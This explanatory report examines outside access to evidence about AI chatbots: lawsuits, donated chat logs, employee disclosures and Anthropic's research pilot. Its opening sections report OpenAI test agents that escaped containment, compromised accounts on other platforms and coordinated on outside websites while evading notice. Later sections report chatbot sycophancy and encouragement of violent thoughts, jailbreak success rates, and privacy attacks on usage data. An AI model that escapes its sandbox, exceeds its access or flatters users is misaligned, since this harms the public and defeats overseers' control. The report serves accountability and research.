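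OpenAI confirmed the episode the day after the Reuters story. Nolan reports that the company didn't say when it had learned of the episode. OpenAI argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behavior and, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, said it was "past time" to define one. The European Commission said it had received an incident report from OpenAI but didn't say when. The date matters because EU rules set deadlines for some reports.

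Two sources told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Four people told them that others at OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen the company's inquiry. OpenAI replied that claims that its legal team had discouraged the investigation were false. It also said that the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face and so wouldn't have belonged in a report on that incident.

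That last point is reasonable, and it shows why the definition of an incident matters. If a company treats each episode separately, it can report fully on one and leave the public unaware of the others. Someone deciding whether to trust OpenAI's tests would have wanted to know in July that agents had already gotten out and coordinated on an outside website.

Volunteers soon found more sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that they had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of these finds were only a handful of posts, and much of the evidence was unconfirmed. The volunteers could read what the agents wrote but usually couldn't tell which company was running them. OpenAI could have checked the posts against its own logs, but by September 10 it had acknowledged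 only the German wiki.

### The inquiries by lawmakers and states

Officials had been asking for information since July. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI on July 31, three days after the company revealed that its models had also compromised accounts on other companies' platforms. A group of states criticized OpenAI in an August 4 letter, on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General (2026), for failing to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated. Representative Casar's office (2026) asked the company in an August 10 letter to publish the logs.

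OpenAI replied to that letter on August 31 but didn't provide the logs. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that the company described plans to shut down dangerous tests automatically. Otherwise, OpenAI mostly referred Casar to its own publications, METR's report, and accounts by Hugging Face and JFrog, which makes the software that the agents had exploited. Casar wrote back that OpenAI still hadn't said how many times its models had reached the internet without permission, or whether it had told any government agency about the incident. OpenAI had mentioned earlier activity in May and June in a footnote to its reply, but didn't describe or count it. Two days later, the public learned about the German wiki.

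Two senators wrote on September 9. The letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), signed by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, contained seven questions and asked for answers by September 24. Five of them were mainly about who knew what:

- every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and acted without authorization;
- every website they had used, and how OpenAI had failed to notice nearly 20,000 posts;
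- whether OpenAI had denied METR and Redwood any information, and why it had given them data for only a limited period;
- when OpenAI learned that its agents might have used other sites, and why it hadn't disclosed this;
- when the board's Safety and Security Committee heard about the breaches, and whether the company had rejected any of its recommendations.

The other two concerned GPT-6 Astra and how hard its reasoning is to monitor. Blumenthal, citing The New York Times, wrote that the investigators had received only one week of data. The agreed period was 18 days, but nearly all the transcripts came from the last week of that period, so his complaint is close to accurate.

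The second letter came from Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee. He asked 16 questions, requested documents by October 1, and complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details", as Deccan Chronicle reported.

On September 16, OpenAI published the standard it had promised, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with reports on six cases of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, add that the company was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. These disclosures partly answer Blumenthal's first question, but he had asked for every incident, and OpenAI chose which ones to publish. Readers don't know whether there were others, or how many. The framework is also voluntary, but if OpenAI keeps to it, outsiders will at least have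 written criteria for judging any future omission.

### A warning that OpenAI kept private

The Hugging Face logs mostly recorded software behavior. It is harder to decide who should see a record of a person's private conversations, even when the record contains a warning.

In February 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account for violent content the previous June but had not told the police. After the shooting, the company said it had considered contacting them at the time but had not seen a credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone.

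This failure, if it was one, was different from the one in July. OpenAI's systems had flagged the account, and its staff had looked at the conversations and made a decision, but they kept the information inside the company.

People know about this account because a shooting followed. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people who never hurt anyone had their accounts banned for similar conversations. Without that number, it is hard to say whether OpenAI set its threshold for reporting too high, or whether it should report every such account.

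A rough calculation shows why the number matters. Suppose that 80 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users are planning a serious attack. An automated system detects 72 of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users, about 80,000 people. If OpenAI reported everyone the system flagged, police would receive the names of more than 1,000 harmless people for each dangerous one. If human reviewers cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept all the real cases, about 800 harmless people would remain, or 11 for each dangerous one. Police might well accept that ratio for a planned massacre, but real reviewers would also mistakenly clear some of the 72 people planning attacks.

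A false report might send police to the home of a novelist, an angry teenager or someone horrified by their own violent thoughts. A visit from armed police can end badly, especially for a person in a mental health crisis. If users believe that a chatbot reports them, some will stop confiding in it, and the company will see fewer warnings and have fewer chances to direct people to help. Therapists face a similar choice when a patient talks about violence, but they know the patient and can ask more questions before deciding whether to report.

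Still, "imminent" looks like the wrong test for a company in OpenAI's position. The ban came about eight months before the attack, and an attack that far off will rarely seem imminent. After banning an account, the company may also be unable to see what the person does next, unless they open another. A better rule might weigh how serious and specific the threat is, such as whether the user names a target and has a weapon, and require a trained person to review each case before the company contacts the police. This rule would catch more real plans but also produce more false reports.

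The public can find out how well such a rule works without reading anyone's conversations. A regulator or auditor could examine a random sample of the accounts that a company banned for violence but didn't report, with the names removed, and check whether staff applied the threshold consistently. The company could publish how many accounts it banned, how many it referred to the police and how many referrals the police found useful. Outsiders could then distinguish a company that is too cautious about reporting users from one that is too eager, which they can't do when the only case they hear about is the one that ended in a shooting.

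## Evidence gathered without the company's permission

Outsiders can get evidence about a model without its developer's help. They can test the model themselves, collect chats from people who agree to share them, read chats that users have posted online, talk to employees, or sue. The New York Times's copyright suit has produced by far the largest set of records, 20 million ChatGPT conversations that a court ordered OpenAI to hand over. The publishers in the suit waited about 20 months for a usable copy, and the public still can't read the conversations.

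### Tests through an ordinary account

The Times began by prompting OpenAI's models with pieces of its own articles. It recorded answers that repeated the articles nearly word for word and attached the results to its December 2023 complaint.

Such tests are inexpensive, and they can prove that a model is capable of a certain behavior. But the Times had chosen prompts likely to produce its articles, so the results couldn't show how often ordinary users received that text. OpenAI called the copying "a rare bug", and the Times had no logs to check that claim. Testers also leave a record with the company. The publishers later said that OpenAI had searched its API logs for the Times's examples soon after the suit began.

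Relying on tests can be unfair to companies too. *Beyond Red Teaming* (NYU Center for Social Media & Politics, 2023) warned that much of the public evidence about chatbots would come from people trying to make them fail. A company can also change or retire a model at any time, so a tester who finds a failure in March may be unable to reproduce it in June.

### Public collections of chats

Researchers built two large collections of conversations by running chatbots themselves. For WildChat, a team from Cornell, the Allen Institute for AI and other institutions offered people free use of OpenAI's models if they let the team record their chats. The 2024 release had a million conversations, and a later one had several million. LMSYS-Chat-1M, from 2023, has a million conversations with 25 models. The conversations come from visitors to Chatbot Arena and to a demonstration of a model called Vicuna.

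The researchers had to pay for or host the models, but anyone who accepts the license can now study the text. Both collections provide little evidence about what happens to a person over time, because visitors didn't need an account. A developer, by contrast, can follow one user's chats for a year and see whether that person becomes more dependent on the chatbot. WildChat's volunteers used OpenAI's models through the API, without ChatGPT's memory or its usual hidden instructions, so the answers they received may have differed from those ChatGPT's users received.

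Publicly shared chats come from the real product. In November 2025, The Washington Post analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had created sharing links for and the Internet Archive had saved. ChatGPT began its answers with "yes" or similar about ten times as often as with "no". This fits the complaint that chatbots agree too readily, but doesn't prove it, since "yes" is often the right answer. The Post also judged about 10% of the chats to be emotional, while Anthropic's estimate for Claude was 2.9%. The products, definitions and samples all differ, so both figures could be right.

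Some people who created a link probably meant to show the chat to one friend. The Post found hundreds of email addresses in the conversations. By then, OpenAI had removed an option that let search engines list shared chats. The removal protected users but also made shared chats harder for researchers to find.

### Data donation

A donor can give researchers months of chats from a real account, then answer questions about their life and what happened afterwards. The NYU center wanted AI companies to make such donations easy. The main alternative is a browser extension that copies chats as they happen. It is expensive to build, misses most phone use and can bring legal threats. NYU researchers had received such threats when they collected data on Facebook.

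The center also thought that donated chats raised no difficult privacy questions, because OpenAI's terms give users ownership of both their messages and the answers. That seems too optimistic, since people tell chatbots about their spouses, patients and coworkers, who haven't agreed to the donation. The center was more cautious about who volunteers, because donors may be unusual in ways that researchers can't measure and therefore can't correct for.

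A study of people harmed by chatbot use, however, needs unusual donors. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Some of the 19 answered a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group. Journalists referred a few after checking the events described in their chats.

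The researchers defined 28 kinds of message and had a Gemini model label the logs. They found that:

- chatbots showed signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of their messages, and misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2%;
- users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of theirs;
- conversations tended to continue much longer after either side expressed romantic interest;
- when users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

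The researchers checked 560 of the labels by hand. Their agreement with the model was 0.57, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement with each other was only slightly higher, at 0.61, so the percentages are approximate.

The study can't show how common such cases are or whether the chatbots caused them, because Moore and colleagues left out logs with no sign of delusions and had no comparison group. For example, 80% of chatbot messages to contented users may be sycophantic too. OpenAI could find out by running the team's published labeling tool on a random sample of its traffic. The study is much better evidence of what happens in the conversations where delusions do appear. Before it, researchers had relied mostly on news stories, a single case study and psychiatrists' notes.

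Donated logs can also improve outside tests. *DelusionEval* (2026) used transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals to build 677 conversation histories, then had newer chatbots continue them. The newer models still showed the worrying behavior. A tester who starts a fresh chat might never see it, because it appears hundreds of messages into a conversation.

Written accounts are easier to collect than logs but depend on memory. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) drew on 185 accounts, and its researchers judged that delusions were present in 102. They withhold the accounts to protect people's privacy and release coded data only under an agreement. Outsiders who obtain sensitive records also have to restrict access to them.

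### Employees who speak out

Employees can reveal things that no collection of chats contains, such as why a company launched a model despite its testers' doubts. Much of what the public knows about the sycophantic ChatGPT update came from employees.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven had worked at OpenAI, and six signed anonymously. They wrote that AI companies had a great deal of non-public information about their systems' risks, but only weak obligations to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws wouldn't help much because those laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks weren't yet regulated.

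The signers asked companies to stop using contracts that forbid criticism about risks, and to give employees an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body. They also said employees who had tried such a process without success should be free to go public. The month before, Vox had reported that departing OpenAI staff could lose their vested shares under their exit agreements if they criticized the company. OpenAI then said it would not enforce those terms.

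Employees' accounts are hard to verify, and people who leave over a dispute are more likely to talk than those who stay. Reporters can reduce these problems by interviewing many people, as the Times did for its investigation of ChatGPT. But employees usually can't take a million users' conversations from the company, and they shouldn't.

### How the publishers got 20 million conversations

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which a court can order a party to hand over evidence. In May 2024 the Times and other news publishers used it to ask OpenAI for chat logs related to their articles. OpenAI replied that it kept old logs in compressed form and couldn't search them without decompressing billions of conversations, so the two sides bargained over a sample. The publishers proposed a method that would have covered more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and eventually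 accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, with identifying details removed.

In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and produce only the relevant conversations. The publishers estimated that these would make up 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample, or 200 to 1,200 conversations. In its objection to producing the rest, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that people use ChatGPT to write intimate letters, manage their money and ask about their immigration status. It called the order one of the largest transfers of private information that a federal district court had ever required.

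Magistrate Judge Ona Wang had ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample that November, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. According to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the judges thought three safeguards were enough: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting how the parties could use the material. OpenAI had cited a case about wiretapped phone calls. Stein correctly replied that ChatGPT's users had given the company their conversations voluntarily, but those users had not expected a newspaper's lawyers to read them.

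The judges had good reason to want the irrelevant chats too. Showing that copying is rare requires counting the conversations in which it didn't happen, and OpenAI's defense depended partly on how people use ChatGPT. If OpenAI had done the search itself, the publishers could not have checked what it missed.

OpenAI produced the sample in December 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, or over 1,000 per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable". A less redacted version followed on January 22. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before the company introduced a filter to block copied text.

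In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. Their motion, filed as News Plaintiffs (2026), alleges that:

- OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the suit began, some of them after Wang had ordered it to preserve them;
- it replaced more than 1.7 million conversations that the publishers had selected for the sample, because of deletions and a processing error;
- it told the court that it had no tool for searching large sets of logs, although it had already built one and had 78 million de-identified conversations to search.

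These are one side's claims. OpenAI has said the 78 million came from the same pool of data as the sample, so they weren't a new source. Some of the deletions also kept a promise to users who had erased their chats or chosen temporary ones. But if the last allegation is right, the court spent months negotiating a sample on a false premise about what OpenAI could do, and only OpenAI could have corrected it.

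The sample has so far helped OpenAI's case. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarizes an October brief in which OpenAI says its expert found 24 verbatim copies in the 20 million conversations. At that rate, 10 billion conversations would contain about 12,000. Microsoft, a defendant in the same litigation, produced 8.2 million conversations from its Copilot chatbot. Abu-Fadel's *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* (2026) reports that 59,545 of these shared at least 16 words with the publishers' news content, but that Microsoft counted only 24 responses by a stricter measure. Because the publishers have the text, they can argue for a different measure.

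As of November 2, 2026, the court had not decided whether OpenAI's copying was lawful (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

### What the Raine family alleges

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to Tech Policy Press, their complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The family's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that those systems tracked his decline "but never stopped" it.

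If the figures are right, OpenAI had a detailed record of the danger while he was alive. But more than half of the flags scored 50% or lower. The total also doesn't show what score would have alerted a person, whether anyone looked, or how many other users had similar scores, though OpenAI's files do.

OpenAI denies responsibility. In a November 2025 court filing, described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), it said that ChatGPT had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported having suicidal thoughts years before he used it. Both sides' counts could be accurate, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a crisis line and still give dangerous answers in between.

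The family filed its case in San Francisco. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI there on December 1. The Raines' allegations remain unproven. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families in the San Francisco litigation who do not yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible.

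### The "privatization of proof"

Most people with a complaint start with much less evidence than the Times or the Raines had. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) studied lawsuits over AI and older automated systems and found a recurring problem that they call the privatization of proof. A court won't order a company to open its records until the claimant shows why they are needed, and the claimant often can't show that without the records.

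Companies that resist requests may argue that the claimant doesn't need the material, because a general description of the system is enough, because the developer's own studies have already validated it, or because a human made the real decision. They may also argue that producing the material would expose trade secrets, invade users' privacy or cost too much.

TrueAllele, a program that analyzes DNA evidence, shows how hard it is to get access to code when the evidence that would justify access is in the code itself. Criminal defendants have asked to examine its source code in 24 proceedings, and courts refused in 21. In one of the exceptions, a New Jersey defendant got access partly because of an audit of a similar program, FST. The audit had found a design choice, invisible in the documentation, that tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt. It was possible only because another court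 had ordered the release of FST's code.

Cen and colleagues list seven things that companies usually have more of than the people suing them:

1. Access to the model.
2. The data used to train and test it.
3. Documentation of how and why the company designed it.
4. Logs and other traces of how people use it.
5. Technical expertise.
6. Computing power.
7. Infrastructure, meaning the tools for searching and analyzing all this.

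The last three get less attention, but they can determine whether the others are useful. In the Times case, the publishers had to search OpenAI's training data on machines that OpenAI provided. They had spent more than 150 hours searching when some of their results were erased, and each side blamed the other.

Cen and colleagues also argue that one kind of access can often replace another. If a developer won't release its source code, for example, good documentation and a chance to run many tests may be enough to answer the same question. This gives courts more room to compromise, but testing a model is a poor substitute for having its logs. Suppose the woman with high blood pressure sues over the pharmacy chatbot's advice. Her expert could ask the same model the same question 1,000 times and find that it recommends ibuprofen in 30 answers. That would show the mistake was possible, but not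 what the chatbot told her, what instructions the chain had added that day or how many other customers received the same advice. The chain may also have switched to a newer model since then.

The paper proposes a three-part test for judges:

1. Would the claimant be unable to prove the case with what they have, but able to prove it with the company's level of access? If not, the request fails.
2. Does the request offer at least as much benefit for its risk as the minimum access needed to reproduce the basic elements of the claim?
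3. Can the company offer something less risky that works equally well?

The second step compares two ratios:

benefit of the request / risk of the request ≥ benefit of the minimum / risk of the minimum

For the woman, the minimum might be her own log, the chain's instructions and a chance to test the same version of the model. Suppose a judge scores this request 6 for benefit and 2 for risk, a ratio of 3. A request for every customer's chats might score 9 on both, a ratio of 1, and fail. A request for a de-identified sample of questions about painkillers might score 8 for benefit and 2 for risk, a ratio of 4, and pass.

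The numbers look more precise than any judge's estimate could be, though the comparison is still a sensible way to organize an argument. A bigger weakness is that the test defines risk as risk to the company. In the Times case, ChatGPT's users had the most to lose from disclosure, but they weren't parties. Under this test, their privacy would count only to the extent that a leak would hurt OpenAI.

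### When the developer and operator are different companies

In US federal courts, a party to a lawsuit must produce relevant documents in its "possession, custody, or control". If the woman sued only the pharmacy chain, she could request its chat logs and instructions. The developer's internal tests would be harder to get, because the developer would be a nonparty. She could subpoena it, but Cen and colleagues note that nonparties have stronger protection against such demands. She could also sue the developer if she had a legal claim against it.

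A developer may likewise say that it doesn't control an operator's records. In their motion, the publishers say OpenAI took this position on logs from ChatGPT's enterprise version, and they allege that OpenAI destroyed nearly all of its API logs. The 20 million conversations came only from consumer accounts. To study how businesses used ChatGPT, the publishers might have had to seek records from each business separately.

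Courts can look past a contract that assigns control of documents to someone else. Federal courts in New York, for example, often ask whether a company has the practical ability to get a document. But under a zero-retention agreement, the developer may have nothing to produce. If the operator also deletes its logs after 30 days, a claimant who takes two months to find a lawyer may be left with only her screenshots.

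### How far these routes weaken the monopoly

People outside AI companies have gathered good evidence, both that a model can fail and of what happened in a particular person's chats. They have much less evidence of how often a failure happens in a current product.

| Collection | Size | Whose chats | When | Who can read them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, 2024 release | 1 million conversations | People who accepted a free chatbot | 2023–24 | Anyone who accepts the license |
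| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million conversations | Visitors to Chatbot Arena and a demo | 2023 | Anyone who accepts the license |
| Washington Post | 47,000 conversations | ChatGPT users who created sharing links | 2024–25 | Anyone who finds the archived pages |
| Moore and colleagues | 391,562 messages | 19 people who reported harm | Donated by early 2026 | The researchers |
| Times litigation sample | 20 million conversations | Consumer users of ChatGPT | December 2022 to November 2024 | The parties' lawyers and experts |

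Only the court's sample comes close to describing a product's ordinary use, and it ends two years before the current models. The protective order prevents a researcher interested in drug advice from using it. None of the collections includes the results of a company's live experiments. Websites where stray AI agents leave public posts, as OpenAI's did, are useful mainly for studying incidents that reach the outside world.

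Lawsuits can still end a company's control over the evidence on a specific question. OpenAI can't simply announce that copying is rare, because its opponents have the conversations and can hire experts to count again. This is the competition between opposed interests that Milgrom and Roberts described. It exists here because large publishers with millions of articles at stake could pay for years of litigation. If a chatbot gives slightly worse advice to customers with poor English, those customers may never learn that they share a problem, and none of them will have lost enough to justify paying for a lawsuit.

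State governments may be better able to act for such people. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that eight state attorneys general separately sued the company on October 14. If those cases reach discovery, the states could ask for records of how ChatGPT treats its users, a subject the publishers had little reason to study.

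## Research access on the company's terms, and how privacy is protected

A company can also voluntarily open its usage records to researchers. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design studies of how people use Claude, each covering about 250,000 conversations. The groups chose the questions, but Anthropic collected the data and gave them only totals and short descriptions (Anthropic, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). This kept the conversations private, but the researchers could not check whether the software had labeled them correctly or whether Anthropic had supplied the sample it promised.

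### The pilot, step by step

Anthropic (2026) believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's own usage data. Harvard academics had studied ChatGPT's traffic a year earlier, but together with OpenAI's staff. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes how the pilot worked:

1. Partners: In February, Anthropic began working with Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR. It already had relationships with all three and trusted them to cope with a rough first attempt.
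2. Agreements: Anthropic could review the work for users' privacy, information that might help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Otherwise, the groups could publish whatever they found.
3. Questions: Each group wrote questions for Claude to answer about every conversation, such as what task the user was working on. Anthropic's staff helped with the wording and assessed legal risk. They say they did not steer the groups away from unflattering subjects.
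4. Rehearsal: Anthropic ran the questions on WildChat, the public collection, so that the groups could see sample results and revise.
5. Legal review: Anthropic's legal and privacy teams held the final questions to the same standards as the company's own research.
6. Main run: Anthropic drew a separate sample for each group from April and May 2026.
7. Manual review: Anthropic's staff read the description of every cluster, or group of similar conversations, and redacted or removed some.
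8. Analysis and release: The groups had about 60 days to write up their results. Anthropic asked for some corrections to how they described its method, and published the data they had received.

Anthropic limited the samples to people on the Free, Pro and Max plans and left out Team, Enterprise and API customers, so the pilot could not have included the pharmacy's chatbot. METR's sample was narrower because it came only from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

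| Group | Conversations | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | Claude.ai | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | Claude Code, the coding agent | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Oxford's figures don't count one question whose results Anthropic withheld completely. The company strongly suspected that faulty wording had produced misleading descriptions.

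Anthropic and Stanford describe the removals differently. Anthropic says it shared most of what the studies revealed about misuse and held back only clusters that described how users had gotten around its safeguards. Stanford's paper, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*, says Anthropic removed conversations that broke its usage policies, which would have excluded the misuse itself. Anyone should be able to check which is right by looking for clusters about misuse in the released data.

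If Stanford's account is right and 4.28% of conversations were missing, a finding of 72% could be from 69% to 73% in the full sample. But a behavior found in 1% of the remaining conversations could occur in up to 5% of the full sample.

The contracts gave the groups real freedom to publish, but Anthropic still chose the partners, approved the questions and will decide whether anyone gets access again. The arrangement is therefore still "independence by permission", as with Meta's election studies.

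### What the groups found

Stanford's team found that 56% of Claude conversations with a task to assess involved consequential or high-stakes work, meaning work that affected outsiders, was hard to undo or could do serious damage. Anthropic summarized this as over half of all Claude conversations. But 34% of conversations had no task to assess, so the share of all conversations is about 37%.

People directed the work in 72% of conversations. Conversations averaged 12.4 turns for high-stakes tasks and 6.5 for trivial ones. Almost half included some friction, such as a misunderstanding, and users often responded by clarifying their request.

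Oxford and METR had only early results when Anthropic published its account in August. Oxford found that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, and pushed back when it refused or disagreed. Cheerful users may also get warmer answers, so this doesn't show that Claude's warmth improved anyone's mood. METR had Claude estimate how long coding tasks would have taken without AI, then compared those estimates with how long the tasks actually took. A task estimated at three hours that took one has a savings factor of 3. Newer models appeared to save more time than older ones.

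None of the groups set out to measure how often Claude gives wrong or dangerous advice. They chose their own subjects, so this may only reflect their interests, but it means the pilot hasn't yet tested how Anthropic would handle a seriously damaging result.

### Errors that nobody can see

A badly worded question can put thousands of conversations in the wrong category. Researchers who can read the conversations notice this quickly. METR checked its transcripts this way in an earlier study of coding agents, *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026). It looked at 100 random messages that its software had classed as typed by a person and found no obvious mistakes. By the rule of three, the error rate for such messages was probably below 3%.

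In the pilot, the groups could check Claude's answers against their own only on WildChat. Stanford's team did this with ten WildChat conversations for each question. At first, Claude's answers matched the team's 56% of the time. The team then rewrote the questions until Claude got all ten right. Ten correct answers on fresh conversations would still be consistent with an error rate of up to 26%, and this result is weaker evidence because the team had adjusted the questions to fit those ten.

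The team also ran the questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations to see whether the answers varied enough to be useful. They measured this with normalized entropy, which is 0 if every conversation gets the same answer and 1 if the answers are spread evenly. Their main questions scored between 0.75 and 0.80. But random answers would score close to 1, so this test can't show that the answers are right.

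WildChat was also a poor stand-in for Claude's traffic because it contains more casual and creative use. Anthropic found that some questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations. Its own researchers usually rewrite their questions many times over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't, because each new dataset would have needed another privacy review.

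Anthropic warns in its published guide to the tool's weaknesses that Claude will find a fault in every conversation if a question asks what Claude did wrong and offers no way to answer "nothing". The instructions also encourage Claude to describe harms clearly, so it may call ordinary agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic's published accuracy figures cover only labels for a conversation's topic. The company warns against applying them to judgments about a model's behavior or a user's feelings, which Oxford was studying.

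These errors can make Claude look worse than it is, so Anthropic has good reason to warn people about them. But Anthropic could also use the same warning to dismiss a correct finding, and an outsider without access to the conversations would find it hard to reply.

### The case for restricting access

People tell chatbots things they might not tell a friend. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, lists medical advice, therapy and sex among the sensitive uses, and adds that employees paste in source code and confidential business data. These users did not agree to let researchers read their chats, and some would stop asking for help if they thought a stranger might read them. A company also can't take back a conversation once it has leaked.

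Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026) describes a further worry for scientists. After OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a major mathematical problem, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster asked whether his and a collaborator's work with Codex could have contributed. OpenAI said it had investigated and ruled this out for their recent activity. The case supports caution about sharing logs, but it also shows how much users depend on the company that holds them, since OpenAI was investigating itself.

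Removing names often isn't enough to protect privacy. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), a researcher took interviews with scientists that Anthropic had released and used AI models with web search to match the projects they described to published papers. This could often identify the paper, and sometimes the scientist. A chat that mentions a rare illness, an unusual job and a small town could identify someone in the same way.

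Logs are also valuable to competitors. Nicholas cites researchers who trained a model on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. The model cost $300 to train and, by their estimate, reached about 90% of the performance of OpenAI's model. Companies have similar concerns about reviews of their internal systems. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because the findings might reveal trade secrets.

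Finally, some conversations contain working instructions for misuse. When WildChat's users tried publicly known prompts for getting around a model's safeguards, they succeeded 70% of the time. A searchable collection of successful attempts on a current model would be very useful to people who want to misuse it. Researchers who received users' images might also end up possessing illegal ones.

Privacy is a strong reason not to hand over raw logs but a much weaker reason to withhold totals, and companies have sometimes used it to justify restrictions it didn't require. In 2021, Facebook shut down a New York University project in which volunteers shared the political ads they saw. Facebook cited a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, but the commission replied that the agreement didn't require this and rebuked the company for using privacy as a pretext. The volunteers had consented,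 and independent reviewers had checked the software.

According to Ferreira's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* (2026), OpenAI has hired hundreds of contractors to review ChatGPT logs, including some with personal information. Giving outside researchers access would increase the privacy risk. But if contractors can read conversations to improve the product, it is hard to argue that researchers could never safely do so to find out whether the product harms people.

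### Minimum group sizes

The simplest protection is to publish nothing about small groups, as Anthropic does when it drops small clusters. But readers can sometimes work out a missing number from the published ones. In the company's example, 70% of a cluster of 100 conversations showed low frustration and 29% showed medium, so the one remaining conversation must have shown high frustration, even if the table leaves that row out.

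Two tables can together reveal a small group even when each meets the minimum group size. Suppose the minimum is 50 users. One table shows that 60 users asked about divorce, and another shows that 59 of them live outside Iceland. A reader can subtract to find that one lives in Iceland.

Anthropic treats a recovered count as a privacy violation only if it reveals something about an identifiable person or organization. This standard is reasonable for the frustrated user, who could be anyone, but it would be less reassuring for the Icelander if her friends knew she used Claude.

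Minimum group sizes can also hide rare harms. If 0.01% of conversations showed signs of psychosis or mania, the rate OpenAI estimates for messages, a sample of 250,000 would include about 25. With a minimum of 50, those 25 could not appear as their own group, even if the software found them all.

### Two attempts to identify users

Before releasing the pilot's data, Anthropic gave it to Imperial College London's AI Security and Privacy Lab, which studies privacy mainly from an attacker's point of view. The testers had two weeks, $1,000 in Claude credits and an offer of more. They could not identify any user, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because its description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. The link did not reveal who had used the project. Anthropic now plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially, which should improve privacy but will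 also hide more rare problems.

The result is reassuring about this release, but it comes from one team working for two weeks, and anyone can keep attacking the published data with better models. Anthropic also set the rules, and it assumed an attacker who could use only what the public could reasonably obtain. That excludes much of what a spouse or an employer knows.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) report a more worrying result from a laboratory experiment on a copy of Anthropic's system. They invented 100 patients, wrote a chat for each and mixed each chat separately with 1,000 real ones from WildChat. An attacker who tampered with the system's input and knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom correctly named the disease 39% of the time, compared with 22% for guessing from the same facts.

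Larger samples gave better protection. In a version where the attacker knew five symptoms, guessing worked 50% of the time and the attack did as follows:

| Chats analyzed | Success of the attack |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 54% |
| 100,000 | 52% |

The pilot was probably safer than any of these because it used 250,000 conversations. Anthropic also thinks such tampering is impractical, because it draws the conversations at random and reveals the dates of a sample only afterwards. Still, the attack exposed two patients even among 100,000 chats. The system's last safeguard, a model that checks each description for private information, flagged none of the 205 descriptions that revealed a disease.

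Tamkin and colleagues had found no private information in the clusters when they audited Clio on 5,000 conversations. Both results can be right, because a system that rarely leaks by accident may still leak when someone tries to make it do so.

### Differential privacy

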